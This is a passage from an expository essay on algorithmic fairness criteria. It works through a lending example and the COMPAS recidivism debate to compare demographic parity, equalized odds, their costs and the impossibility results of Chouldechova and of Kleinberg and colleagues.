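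These arguments concern the distribution of something people want, and they are weaker when a model only estimates a fact. Souverain and Égré (2024), in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, use American census data from 1994, in which 4% of people under 29 earned more than $50,000, compared with 24% of those aged 29 to 37. A model that predicted high earnings for equal shares of both age groups would be wrong about many people. Souverain and Égré treat gaps in selection rates as a sign that something may need attention, but argue that equalized odds, which compares error rates, is a better guide to correcting the model.

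### Four hundred loans in each group

Now suppose the original records are accurate and the lender must split its 800 loans equally between the two groups. To get as many repayments as possible, it approves a random 400 of group 1's 600 High applicants and all of group 2's High and Medium applicants.

| | One cut-off: group 1 | One cut-off: group 2 | Parity: group 1 | Parity: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
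| High applicants approved | 600 of 600 | 200 of 200 | 400 of 600 | 200 of 200 |
| Medium applicants approved | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Repaid loans | 480 | 160 | 320 | 260 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |

Repayments fall from 640 to 580. The effect on how individual applicants are treated is larger. Medium applicants in group 2 now always get a loan and those in group 1 never do, although both have a 50% chance of repaying. High applicants in group 1 have a two-thirds chance of a loan, which is lower than the chance for Medium applicants in group 2. The rule violates unawareness because the lender has to know each applicant's group to apply it. It also violates individual fairness under any distance that treats people in the same band as alike. Some training methods aim for equal selection rates without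 using the group when making decisions.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), whom Baer and colleagues quote, object that parity often "cripples the utility" of a predictor when the outcome is correlated with the protected attribute. This is true even for a lender with perfect foresight, which would approve exactly the 1,000 people who would repay. Since 620 of them are in group 1 and 380 in group 2, the approval rates would differ by 24 percentage points. To equalize the rates while making the same number of loans, the lender would have to refuse 120 people in group 1 who would repay and approve 120 in group 2 who would default.

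This objection depends on trusting Y, the recorded outcome. If someone adopted parity because the repayment records are biased, it won't trouble them that parity rules out predicting those records perfectly. But this is a drawback that people have to accept if they trust the records and think injustice produced the gap in repayment rates.

### Equal rates with careless selection

Hardt, Price and Srebro also object that parity does not guarantee fairness, because a decision-maker can accept qualified people in one group and random people in another. Suppose the lender chooses group 1's 400 borrowers as before but picks group 2's at random. On average, it will approve 80 High, 80 Medium and 240 Low applicants in group 2, of whom 64 + 40 + 48 = 152 will repay. Careful selection would have produced 260 repayments at the same 40% selection rate.

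This can happen without malice, and Hardt, Price and Srebro note that it arises naturally when a model has little or no training data on one group. It can also save the lender money. Careful selection in group 2 is worth 324 units to the lender, because it turns 108 defaults into repayments, and each replaces a loss of two units with a gain of one. If assessing the group's 1,000 applicants would cost more than 324 units, a lender that must make 400 loans there is better off choosing borrowers at random.

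The lender's records will then show that 80% of borrowers in group 1 repaid, compared with 38% in group 2. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which bad selection creates a poor track record that seems to justify later discrimination. A hostile lender could even approve 400 Low applicants, of whom only 80 would repay. Dwork and colleagues mention a similar practice in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, and the firm takes less care to invite the strongest ones. *Machine learning fairness notions* observes that several fairness criteria can be gamed, but parity is particularly easy to game.

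Defenders of parity can reply that a regulator could combine it with other checks. The regulator could add a condition on how the lender treats people within each group, as fair affirmative action does, or compare repayment rates with those the lender's scores predicted. Both checks rely on some measure of merit, so they bring back some of the trust in records that parity was meant to avoid.

### Gaps inside the groups

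Equal rates for whole groups can also hide large differences within them. Suppose half of each group are women, and the lender makes these loans:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 350 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Group 2 | 50 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Both groups | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 800 of 2,000 |

Men in group 1 are seven times as likely to get a loan as women in group 1, and the reverse is true in group 2. An auditor who tests each attribute separately finds no disparity, because the selection rate is 40% in both groups and for both sexes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), which shows that selection rates can be equal across whole groups but differ widely between subgroups that combine several attributes.

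Dwork and colleagues had described a related practice they call subset targeting. In one of their examples, an advertiser must show an advertisement to equal shares of HIV-positive people and the general population, but especially wants to reach people with AIDS. It can meet the requirement by showing the advertisement to many people with AIDS and few other HIV-positive people.

Testing every subgroup quickly becomes impractical as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so a pool of 2,000 applicants would average about two people in each. A selection rate measured on two people is almost no evidence about the rule, so an auditor has to decide which subgroups matter most.

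### The cheapest way to meet the target

In all these cases, the decision-maker meets the statistical requirement without providing what people wanted from it. Optimisation makes this likely, because an optimiser that maximises profit subject to equal selection rates will choose the most profitable rule with equal rates, whatever the reason for the requirement.

If the lender in the lending example can choose how many loans to make, parity leaves both group 1 and the lender worse off and benefits no one. Lending to 40% of each group earns 140 units, compared with 320 under the one-cut-off rule. Lending to 20% of each group earns 160, the most the lender can make under parity. The lender therefore chooses 20%, refusing 400 High applicants in group 1 whom it would otherwise have approved and making no additional loans in group 2.

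Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and Baumann and colleagues list it among the main limitations of standard group criteria. One alternative they discuss is maximin, which makes the worst-off group's result as good as possible and allows any inequality that helps to do so. Without a cap on the number of loans, the lender could approve 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 and earn 220 units. The lender would earn more than under the 40% parity rule and neither group would get fewer loans, but the 20-point gap in approval rates violates parity. This option is unavailable when the lender has money for exactly 800 loans, as in the original example, because each extra loan to group 2 must then come from group 1.

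### What happens to credit scores afterwards

So far, a loan has counted as a benefit whether or not the borrower repays it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, drop that assumption and model the effect of loans on later credit scores. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by c₊ and a default lowers it by c₋, so someone whose chance of repaying is ρ can expect a change of

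Δ = c₊ρ − c₋(1 − ρ).

Under the model's assumptions, refusal leaves scores unchanged on average, so a group's mean score changes by the sum of Δ over its approved members, divided by the size of the group.

In their simulation, Liu and colleagues set the gain from repayment at 75 points and the loss from default at 150. With these figures, a loan changes a High applicant's score by 30 points on average, a Medium applicant's by −37.5 and a Low applicant's by −105. For group 2 in the lending example, this gives:

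| Loans in group 2 | Selection rate | Change in group 2's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| All High applicants | 20% | +6.0 |
| All High and Medium applicants | 40% | −1.5 |
| All High and Medium, and 200 Low applicants | 60% | −22.5 |
| A random 400 | 40% | −25.8 |

The mean score improves until the lender has approved all the High applicants, then falls with each Medium applicant it adds. Above a selection rate of 36%, the group ends up with a lower mean score than it started with. Liu and colleagues call this active harm. In their terms, relative harm means that a group does worse than it would have under a lender that only maximised profit.

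They prove that parity causes active harm if the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population and lending to it at the rate the bank would choose for the advantaged group would lower that group's mean score. Size matters because a bank forced to use one rate for both groups weighs its losses in one against its profits in the other, and a smaller group's defaults cost the bank less. In the lending example, a bank free to choose the number of loans would lend to 20% of each group if they were equal in size. It would lend to 40% of each if group 2 made up less than 44% of applicants, and to 60% if group 2 made up less than 22%. At 60%, group 2's mean score would fall by 22.5 points.

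Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity lowered the Black group's expected mean score, while profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously, and parity no longer lowered that score. The repayment rates came from real data, but the gains and losses in credit score were assumptions. The simulation therefore shows what can happen under plausible figures, not the measured effect of an actual policy.

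Other assumptions would favour parity. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 50 points, a loan would raise a Medium applicant's score by 12.5 points on average. Lending to 40% of group 2 would then raise its mean score by 12.5 points, compared with 10 under the one-cut-off rule. Liu and colleagues show more generally that parity improves on profit maximisation when the bank was lending less to the disadvantaged group than would benefit it most, and parity raises the lending rate but not too far. They also find this more likely when the bank underestimates the group's scores. In the earlier case of understated records, all 400 loans to group 2 go to people who are really High applicants, and the group's mean score rises by 12 points instead of 6.

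The comparison with profit maximisation also assumes that any loan the bank expects to profit from will raise the borrower's expected score. This makes sense if the bank loses the whole sum when a borrower defaults. But a lender that makes money from late fees or seized collateral could profit from loans that ruin its customers, and then the unconstrained rule could cause active harm too.

### Longer-run effects and the charge of short-sightedness

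In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine when a fairer rule leads to better results over time. They compare rules that give different weights to fairness and to the decision-maker's losses. Before deployment, each rule offers the best available trade-off between the two. They then evaluate each rule on the population that results from using it, because loans change the scores people have when they next apply.

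They show that a fairer rule can be better on both counts. If fairness means reducing the burden on the worst-off group, which never requires lowering anyone's acceptance rate, it is enough that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point makes them less costly to the lender afterwards than refusing them does. If fairness means closing the gap between groups, as demographic parity does, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must also outweigh any loss from accepting fewer people in the advantaged group.

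However, a gain for the decision-maker does not always benefit applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues measured the decision-maker's losses by its mistakes and found that losses could fall because people had become less qualified. For example, a lender makes few mistakes about applicants who are almost certain to default, because it can correctly refuse them all.

Equal selection rates can also have benefits that a one-step model does not capture. Liu and colleagues describe a labour market model by Hu and Chen (2018) in which workers pass through temporary jobs before entering permanent ones. In this model, requiring parity in the temporary market provably leads to an equitable long-run equilibrium in the permanent one. This resembles older economic arguments for affirmative action, in which a temporary intervention changes the conditions that made it necessary.

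Card and Smith complain that outcome-based criteria consider only the immediate effects on the people being decided about. These results support their point about immediate effects well, because the same equal selection rates can raise or lower a group's later scores. The direction depends on the penalty for default, the size of the group and the accuracy of the records, and the definition of parity includes none of these. The models provide much less evidence about people outside the decision, because Liu and colleagues follow only the borrowers' own group and leave out effects on families, local businesses and the bank's other customers.

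The same complaint applies to a ban on using the protected attribute and to a rule that maximises this year's profit, since both also ignore later effects. Card and Smith accept that parity might improve access to credit for people historically denied it. Their argument is against adopting parity without studying its effects, and is compatible with adopting it afterwards.

Liu and colleagues suggest pursuing the long-term goal directly, by making the loans that most improve the disadvantaged group's mean score while limiting the bank's loss of profit. With a 150-point penalty for default, the bank would lend only to High applicants in group 2. With a 50-point penalty, it would also lend to Medium applicants if it could afford the cost of 100 units. The method requires a good estimate of how loans affect different borrowers, which has to come from repayment records. A defender of parity who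 distrusts those records will also distrust the estimate, particularly for group 2's Medium applicants, whom the lender has always refused.

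## Equalized odds: equal error rates

Demographic parity counts how many people in each group get a loan and ignores whether they would repay it. Equalized odds takes repayment into account by comparing the groups twice, once among people who would repay and once among people who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as the requirement that the decision D be independent of the protected attribute A given the true outcome Y. For a yes-or-no decision and any two groups a and a′, this means

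P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a′) for y = 1 and y = 0.

The condition for y = 1 makes the true positive rates equal, and the condition for y = 0 makes the false positive rates equal. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equality of opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Under this criterion, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but people who would default need not. The one-cut-off rule violates both criteria, because both rates are higher in group 1.

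### Perfect foresight and hindsight

A lender with perfect foresight would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds, because its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate 0% in both groups. Hardt and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because the criterion always permits perfectly accurate predictions and becomes easier to meet as predictions improve. Baer and colleagues reply that the argument is an artefact of yes-or-no outcomes and is weaker when a model predicts a quantity. The argument is also of little use for judging imperfect predictors. The lender's actual scores are exactly right about each band, but they still lead to a 35-point gap in true positive rates.

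Equalized odds seems to combine features of treatment-based and outcome-based criteria. Like individual fairness, it compares people who are alike in a relevant way, in this case whether they would repay, and requires that they fare alike regardless of group. But it guarantees this only on average across all the repayers in a group. It also applies only in hindsight, because a lender doesn't know Y when deciding and so can't tell which applicants are equally qualified.

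### Finding error rates that both groups can reach

Hardt and colleagues use post-processing, which adjusts how the lender uses a trained model's scores without changing the model. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for enforcing limits on error rates. The first step is to calculate the error rates that each cut-off would produce in each group.

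| Lender approves | Group 1: false positive rate | Group 1: true positive rate | Group 2: false positive rate | Group 2: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High | 31.6% | 77.4% | 6.5% | 42.1% |
| High and Medium | 57.9% | 93.5% | 22.6% | 68.4% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plotting each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate gives four points per group. The lender can reach any point on the straight line between two neighbouring points by deciding some applications at random. For example, if it approves all High applicants and tosses a coin for each Medium one, it lands halfway between the points for the second and third rows. These lines form the group's ROC curve, which shows the best true positive rate available at each false positive rate. The lender can also reach points below the curve, down to the diagonal where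 approvals are purely random, by ignoring some of what it knows.

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie on or below both curves. The best candidates are on whichever curve is lower. In the lending example, group 2's curve is higher at first and group 1's is higher later. They cross where group 1's line from "nobody" to "High" meets group 2's line from "High and Medium" to "everyone":

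2.452 × FPR = 0.592 + 0.408 × FPR,

where FPR is the false positive rate. The solution is a false positive rate of 29.0% and a true positive rate of 71.0%. This is the lender's most profitable choice under equalized odds as long as a default loses between 0.41 and 2.45 times what a repaid loan earns. The lender in the example loses twice as much, so it chooses the crossing point.

The last step is to find the cut-off or lottery that takes each group there.

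| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High applicants approved | 91.7% | 100% |
| Medium applicants approved | 0% | 100% |
| Low applicants approved | 0% | 8.3% |
| Loans | about 550 | about 450 |
| Repaid loans | about 440 | about 270 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

The gap in selection rates shrinks from 40 points to 10, and group 2 gets more than twice as many loans as before. But with the credit-score figures that Liu and colleagues used, including a 150-point penalty for default, group 2's mean score would fall by about 7 points.

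The table also shows that equal average rates guarantee little to any one person. Although 71% of repayers in each group get loans, a repayer in the Medium band always gets one in group 2 and never gets one in group 1.

The lender needs repayment data to choose the cut-offs, but only the applicant's score and group to make each decision. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best estimate the available data allow, the adjusted rule is the best of all rules that satisfy equalized odds. If the score is close to the best estimate, the adjusted rule is also close to the best. Equality of opportunity is simpler to achieve, because the two groups need to match only in their true positive rates. When scores vary continuously, one fixed cut-off per group is enough, and no decisions need to be randomized.

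### What the adjustment costs

Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers, using the same 2003 credit scores as Liu and colleagues. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed a loan was profitable if the borrower's chance of not defaulting was above 82%.

| Rule | Credit scores: share of the highest possible profit | Lending example: share of the highest possible profit | Lending example: repaid loans out of 800 |
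|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 99.3% | 100% | 640 |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% | 66% | 599 |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 41% | 568 |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 50% | 580 |

With a single cut-off, Black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones, while under demographic parity they were more likely to. The lender lost less than a quarter as much profit under equality of opportunity as under demographic parity. Equalized odds cost the lender over twice as much as equality of opportunity, because the scores predicted default more accurately for white borrowers and the lender could not use that extra accuracy. Hardt and colleagues write that everyone must be classified "as poorly as the hardest group". Lending also became more cautious, so non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

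These profits are illustrative. Defaulting on any account is much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan, and Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between the criteria more clearly.

The ranking of the criteria doesn't hold in general either. In the lending example, equalized odds is more expensive than parity. If the lender has money for only 800 loans, it must select group 2's borrowers less carefully than it could, so that its error rates there match those in group 1. One way to do this is to approve all 200 High applicants in group 2, 80 Medium ones and 80 Low ones, while refusing the other 120 Medium applicants. Equality of opportunity avoids this but can lead to levelling down. If the lender can choose how many loans to make, the most profitable way to satisfy the criterion is to lower group 1's true positive rate to 42.1% by refusing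 about 274 High applicants there, while lending no more to group 2.

### The applicant who loses the lottery

At the crossing point, about 50 High applicants in group 1 lose the lottery, even though the lender expected to profit from each of them. Every High applicant in group 1 had the same chance in the draw, but those who lost can complain that every Medium applicant in group 2, and about 50 Low ones, got a loan.

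Some philosophers think lotteries can make an allocation fairer. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on John Broome's theory, in which people have stronger or weaker claims to a good. A fair lottery gives better chances to people with stronger claims but still gives people with weaker claims some chance. If an applicant's claim depends on their chance of repaying, the lender's lottery does neither. High applicants in group 1 have a lower chance of a loan than Medium applicants in group 2, and Medium applicants in group 1 have no chance. Broome was also concerned with scarce goods such as donated kidneys, whereas this lender has the money and would profit from making the loans. It refuses these applicants only to keep the two groups' error rates the same.

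A defender of equalized odds could say that applicants have a claim to a loan if they would in fact repay it. Repayers in both groups then have equal claims and, on average, equal chances of getting a loan. But a repayer who loses the lottery can never show that they would have repaid, because they never receive the loan.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. I think it describes the best complaint available to the person who loses out.

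People may object to a procedure that exposes them to a higher risk of error than necessary. The lender had enough information to avoid refusing these applicants but did not use it. Under the one-cut-off rule, repayers in group 2 faced a 58% risk of wrongful refusal, compared with 23% in group 1. That is a reason to lend more in group 2, but it does not require refusing anyone in group 1. The lender could instead approve every High applicant and group 2's Medium applicants, without a lottery. Profit would be 220 units, compared with 131 with the lotteries, but the groups' true positive rates would still differ by 9 points, as would their false positive rates.

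Chance can affect decisions without being disclosed. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that a widely available program for this kind of adjustment gave different results in otherwise identical runs. The program used random numbers to choose between cut-offs, and the starting point of the random sequence had not been fixed. Fixing it makes the results repeatable, but a different starting point would still favour different people. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show that fairness adjustments can also make a decision depend more on which of several equally good models a developer happened to train. An individual's result may then be largely a matter of luck, even if the group statistics look excellent. They recommend combining several models, which makes the predictions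 more consistent.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds depends on Y, so errors in the records affect both the test and the adjustment. Suppose that 240 of group 2's Low applicants whom the records count as defaulters would really repay. Both groups then have a true base rate of 62%, but the gap in true positive rates under the one-cut-off rule is larger than the records show, because the lender refuses all 240. Group 2's true positive rate is really 160 out of 620, or 25.8%, instead of 42.1%. If the lender equalises the recorded rates at 71.0%, group 2's real rate will still be only about 47%.

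In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) found the same pattern in criminal justice. Tools that predict reoffending learn from arrests, and for some crimes the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people who commit the same offence. Using data on the risk tool COMPAS, they supposed that white defendants actually reoffended at the rate recorded for Black defendants. This would mean that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught. Under most assumptions about which defendants these were, the racial gaps in error rates grew.

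An auditor who suspects such errors in the records can calculate how much error would overturn a finding, as Fogliato and colleagues propose. In their data, even small biases could do so. Another response is to predict an outcome that people record more reliably. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead of minor crime for this reason.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) argues that equality of opportunity can correct for training data that under-represent one group and mislabel some of its members. If the bias is not too severe, the rule that is most accurate on the biased data, among those that satisfy equality of opportunity, is truly the best rule. If the bias is too severe, choosing a rule this way may lead to approving everyone or refusing everyone.

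The effect of recording errors on the true positive rate depends on which repayers the records miss. If they miss a random half of group 2's repayers, the remaining half are still a representative sample, and the rate calculated from them is about right. In the example of the 240 hidden repayers, all the errors are in the Low band, so the recorded repayers are not representative, and equalising the groups' recorded rates leaves a large gap between their actual rates.

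### Outcomes hidden by past refusals

A lender sees repayment only from people it approved. Suppose it used to lend to High and Medium applicants in group 1 but only to High applicants in group 2, and it now tests the one-cut-off rule on its past borrowers. In group 2, the rule approves every past borrower who repaid, for a true positive rate of 100%. In group 1, it approves 480 of the 580 who repaid, or 83%. Group 2 appears to have the advantage, but among all applicants its true positive rate is 42.1%, compared with 77.4% for group 1. A lender that equalised the rates using these records could refuse some of group 2's High applicants.

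Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that under certain conditions the unfairness that remains after such an adjustment harms the same group as the original prejudice. If past decision-makers demanded more of one group, the members who appear in the data are unusually strong, and a cut-off that suits them is too strict for the group as a whole. Kallus and Zhou also found this effect in data from New York's stop-and-frisk policing.

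Their remedy is to reweight the data. If the lender had approved a random tenth of group 2's Medium and Low applicants, it could count each of them ten times and get a reasonable estimate of the true rates. This works only if the lender approved at least some people of every type. In the example it never lent to Medium or Low applicants in group 2, so it has no repayment data for them to reweight. Lending to a random tenth of them would mean 80 loans, of which about 22 would be repaid, at an expected cost of 94 units. Whether measuring fairness is worth that cost probably depends on how much the lender distrusts its past decisions.

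### Error rates under a single cut-off

Even with perfect records, comparing error rates has a problem that Corbett-Davies and Goel call infra-marginality. A lender holds everyone to the same standard if it uses the same cut-off for everyone, but error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below that cut-off. Suppose another 500 Low applicants from group 2 apply, of whom 100 would repay, and the one-cut-off rule refuses them all. Group 2's true positive rate drops from 42.1% to 33.3%, and its false positive rate from 6.5% to 3.9%, although the cut-off is still the same for everyone. A gap in error rates may therefore reflect a double standard, or only a difference in who applied.

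Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that equalising error rates can hurt both groups. In their example, judges decide which defendants to detain before trial, and a false positive is a detained defendant who would not have committed a violent crime. They suppose that the best policy for everyone is to detain people whose risk is above 25%. With data from Broward County in Florida, equal false positive rates would require cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. The standard for white defendants would be too strict, and the overly lenient standard for black defendants would harm black communities if most victims of violent crime live in the same community as the offender.

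Defenders of equalized odds can accept all of this and still think error rates matter. Souverain and Égré see the criterion as a way to distribute mistakes equally among people whose true outcomes are the same. Repayers in group 2 are more likely to be refused than repayers in group 1, which burdens them even if the lender has no double standard. The lender also partly controls the spread of scores, because the spread depends on what the lender knows about people. Suppose rent records showed that 100 of group 2's Low applicants had an 80% chance of repaying. The one-cut-off rule would approve them, and group 2's true positive rate would rise from 42.1% to 63.2% without any difference in treatment.

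Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria encourage lenders to look for such information, because lenders then bear the cost of predicting badly for one group. In the lending example, the rent records would be worth 40 units to a lender using one cut-off and 105 units under equality of opportunity, which supports the argument. But under full equalized odds they would be worth only 12, because group 1's less favourable curve would prevent the lender from using them.

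Corbett-Davies and Goel object to the incentive argument, saying that a high false positive rate is not a sign of poor information. In the Broward County data, predictions were slightly more accurate for Black defendants than for white ones (AUC of 0.76 versus 0.75), yet the false positive rate for Black defendants was much higher. They could equalise the false positive rates by worsening the predictions for Black defendants until the AUC was 0.57, barely better than chance. This is a strong objection to requiring equal false positive rates alone. It is a weaker objection to equalized odds, because such poor predictions would also miss many of the Black defendants who did go on to offend, leaving the true positive rates unequal.

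Auditors who want to detect a double standard can estimate the cut-offs directly. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) developed a test that estimates each group's cut-off together with its distribution of risk, and applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. It found that comparing success rates alone could give misleading results there.

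### Different models with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues identify a further limit on what error rates can show. In their example, one lender predicts repayment from financial activity and adjusts for race, or for a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. Another lender uses only income, which differs by race and directly affects repayment. Only the first seems to be profiling applicants. Yet in the case they construct, the scores, outcomes and races have exactly the same joint distribution for both lenders, so any test based only on these three things must give the same result for both.

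Both scores violate equalized odds, and the same correction fixes both. It removes the first lender's use of race but introduces race into the second lender's rule, as a form of affirmative action. Equalized odds can therefore move a rule closer to equal treatment or further from it, depending on why the original scores differed, and that reason cannot be determined from the error rates. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend using violations to find problems that need investigation, not as proof of unfairness.

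### Results from eight domains

Most tests of post-processing have used one dataset or a few familiar ones. Narla's study, published in September 2026, applied the same program to eight evaluations, using seven independent data sources. For each evaluation, Narla trained three standard models, then adjusted the cut-offs of two or three of them for demographic parity and, separately, for equalized odds. The figures below are the largest gaps between groups in true or false positive rates, in percentage points, before and after the adjustment for equalized odds.

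| Evaluation and protected attribute | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (race) | 70.1 → 65.4 | 100.0 → 65.9 |
| Income (race) | 72.8 → 31.4 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Law school (race) | 54.3 → 6.0 | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| Law school, processed differently (race) | 54.3 → 6.1 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
| Mathematics students (sex) | 20.4 → 18.8 | 31.4 → 11.4 |
| Health care (race) | 3.4 → 3.0 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
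| Consumer loans (income band) | 3.8 → 4.7 | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Farm loans (type of business) | 0.5 → 4.7 | 7.3 → 17.7 |

The adjustment helped most where the original gap was large. The gap narrowed in 12 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but in only 3 of the 7 where it had been below 10. Both counts include the third type of model, the random forest, which Narla adjusted in only five of the evaluations. The adjustment for demographic parity showed a similar pattern, reducing the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases with a large initial gap and increasing it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. Some of the smaller changes, such as those for consumer loans, may be due to chance.

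Several of the worst results came from how Narla measured the gaps or chose the cut-offs. The reoffending test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a few people could determine the largest gap. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduces the initial gap from 100 points to 29.6. The random forests had also almost memorised the records that Narla used to choose the cut-offs. Among the mathematics students, the adjustment for parity increased the random forest's gap in selection rates from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the cut-offs on records that were not used to train the model, the gap fell to 0.7.

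A small gap can also hide a large change in how a model treats everyone. Before the adjustment, the gradient-boosting model for consumer loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income band as for the highest. Afterwards, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every band, up from less than 4%, although only 20% defaulted. The fairness constraint was not the only cause, because the program also chose cut-offs that gave equal weight to accuracy on defaulters and on repayers, which the original model did not do. Narla did not test that change without the constraint.

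## The impossibility results of Kleinberg and Chouldechova

Equalized odds compares people who have the same true outcome, while calibration compares people who have the same score. In 2016, critics and defenders of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, publicly disagreed about which comparison to use to judge its fairness. Researchers then proved that, with rare exceptions, no tool could have met both criteria, because the groups had different base rates.

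### Two readings of one table

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and Broward County in Florida uses it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and looked up which defendants faced a new criminal charge within two years. It treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and scores of 5 to 10 as higher risk. A positive prediction here means higher risk, which is unfavourable to the defendant, whereas in the lending example it means a loan.

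| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (100% minus the true positive rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

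ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to be labeled low risk. When the journalists counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely to be wrongly labeled high risk.

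Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, defended it by citing its predictive values. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, roughly the same share of each group reoffended, so a judge could read the label the same way for both. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, the company objected that the journalists used statistics that did not account for the groups' different base rates.

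Some of the figures in the table are wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists assembled their data, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Predictive values, however, depend on how common reoffending is. If the overall error rates stay the same, correcting the base rate lowers the overall predictive value from 61% to about 52%. The racial gap in error rates is therefore more reliable than the exact predictive values, although the predictive values could still be similar for the two groups.

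### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings are connected. Take a group of n people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for a rule's true and false positive rates. The rule produces p × n × TPR true positives and (1 − p) × n × FPR false positives, so the ratio of false to true positives is

(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR).

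The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of positives that are true, so the same ratio also equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

The one-cut-off rule in the lending example has a PPV of 80% in both groups. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1.632 × 0.25 × 0.774 = 0.316 for group 1 and 0.613 × 0.25 × 0.421 = 0.065 for group 2, the same rates found earlier.

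If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the factor p / (1 − p) differs between them, so if their true positive rates are equal, their false positive rates must differ. In the lending example, group 1's false positive rate would have to be 2.66 times group 2's. The exceptions are rules with no false positives. A lender who could identify half of each group's repayers with certainty, and approved only them, would have a TPR of 50%, an FPR of 0% and a PPV of 100% in both groups.

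COMPAS's error rates therefore had to differ in some way once its predictive values were equal. Chouldechova considers what a designer could give up instead. Keeping the predictive values equal and also equalising the false positive rates would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. Similarly, the lender would have to approve only about 123 of group 1's 600 High applicants. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases it may be better to let the predictive values differ and equalise both error rates.

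The gap can be harmful even though it is unavoidable. Suppose courts gave every defendant with a higher-risk label a sentence 12 months longer than that of a defendant with a low-risk label. Among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve 12 × (0.448 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, longer on average than white defendants. Among people who would reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.4 months longer. Chouldechova found that the gap in false positive rates persisted among defendants with few earlier offences, and that it shrank but remained large after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. This calculation of extra time served applies to penalties, but some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a higher-risk label can be a benefit.

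### Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups
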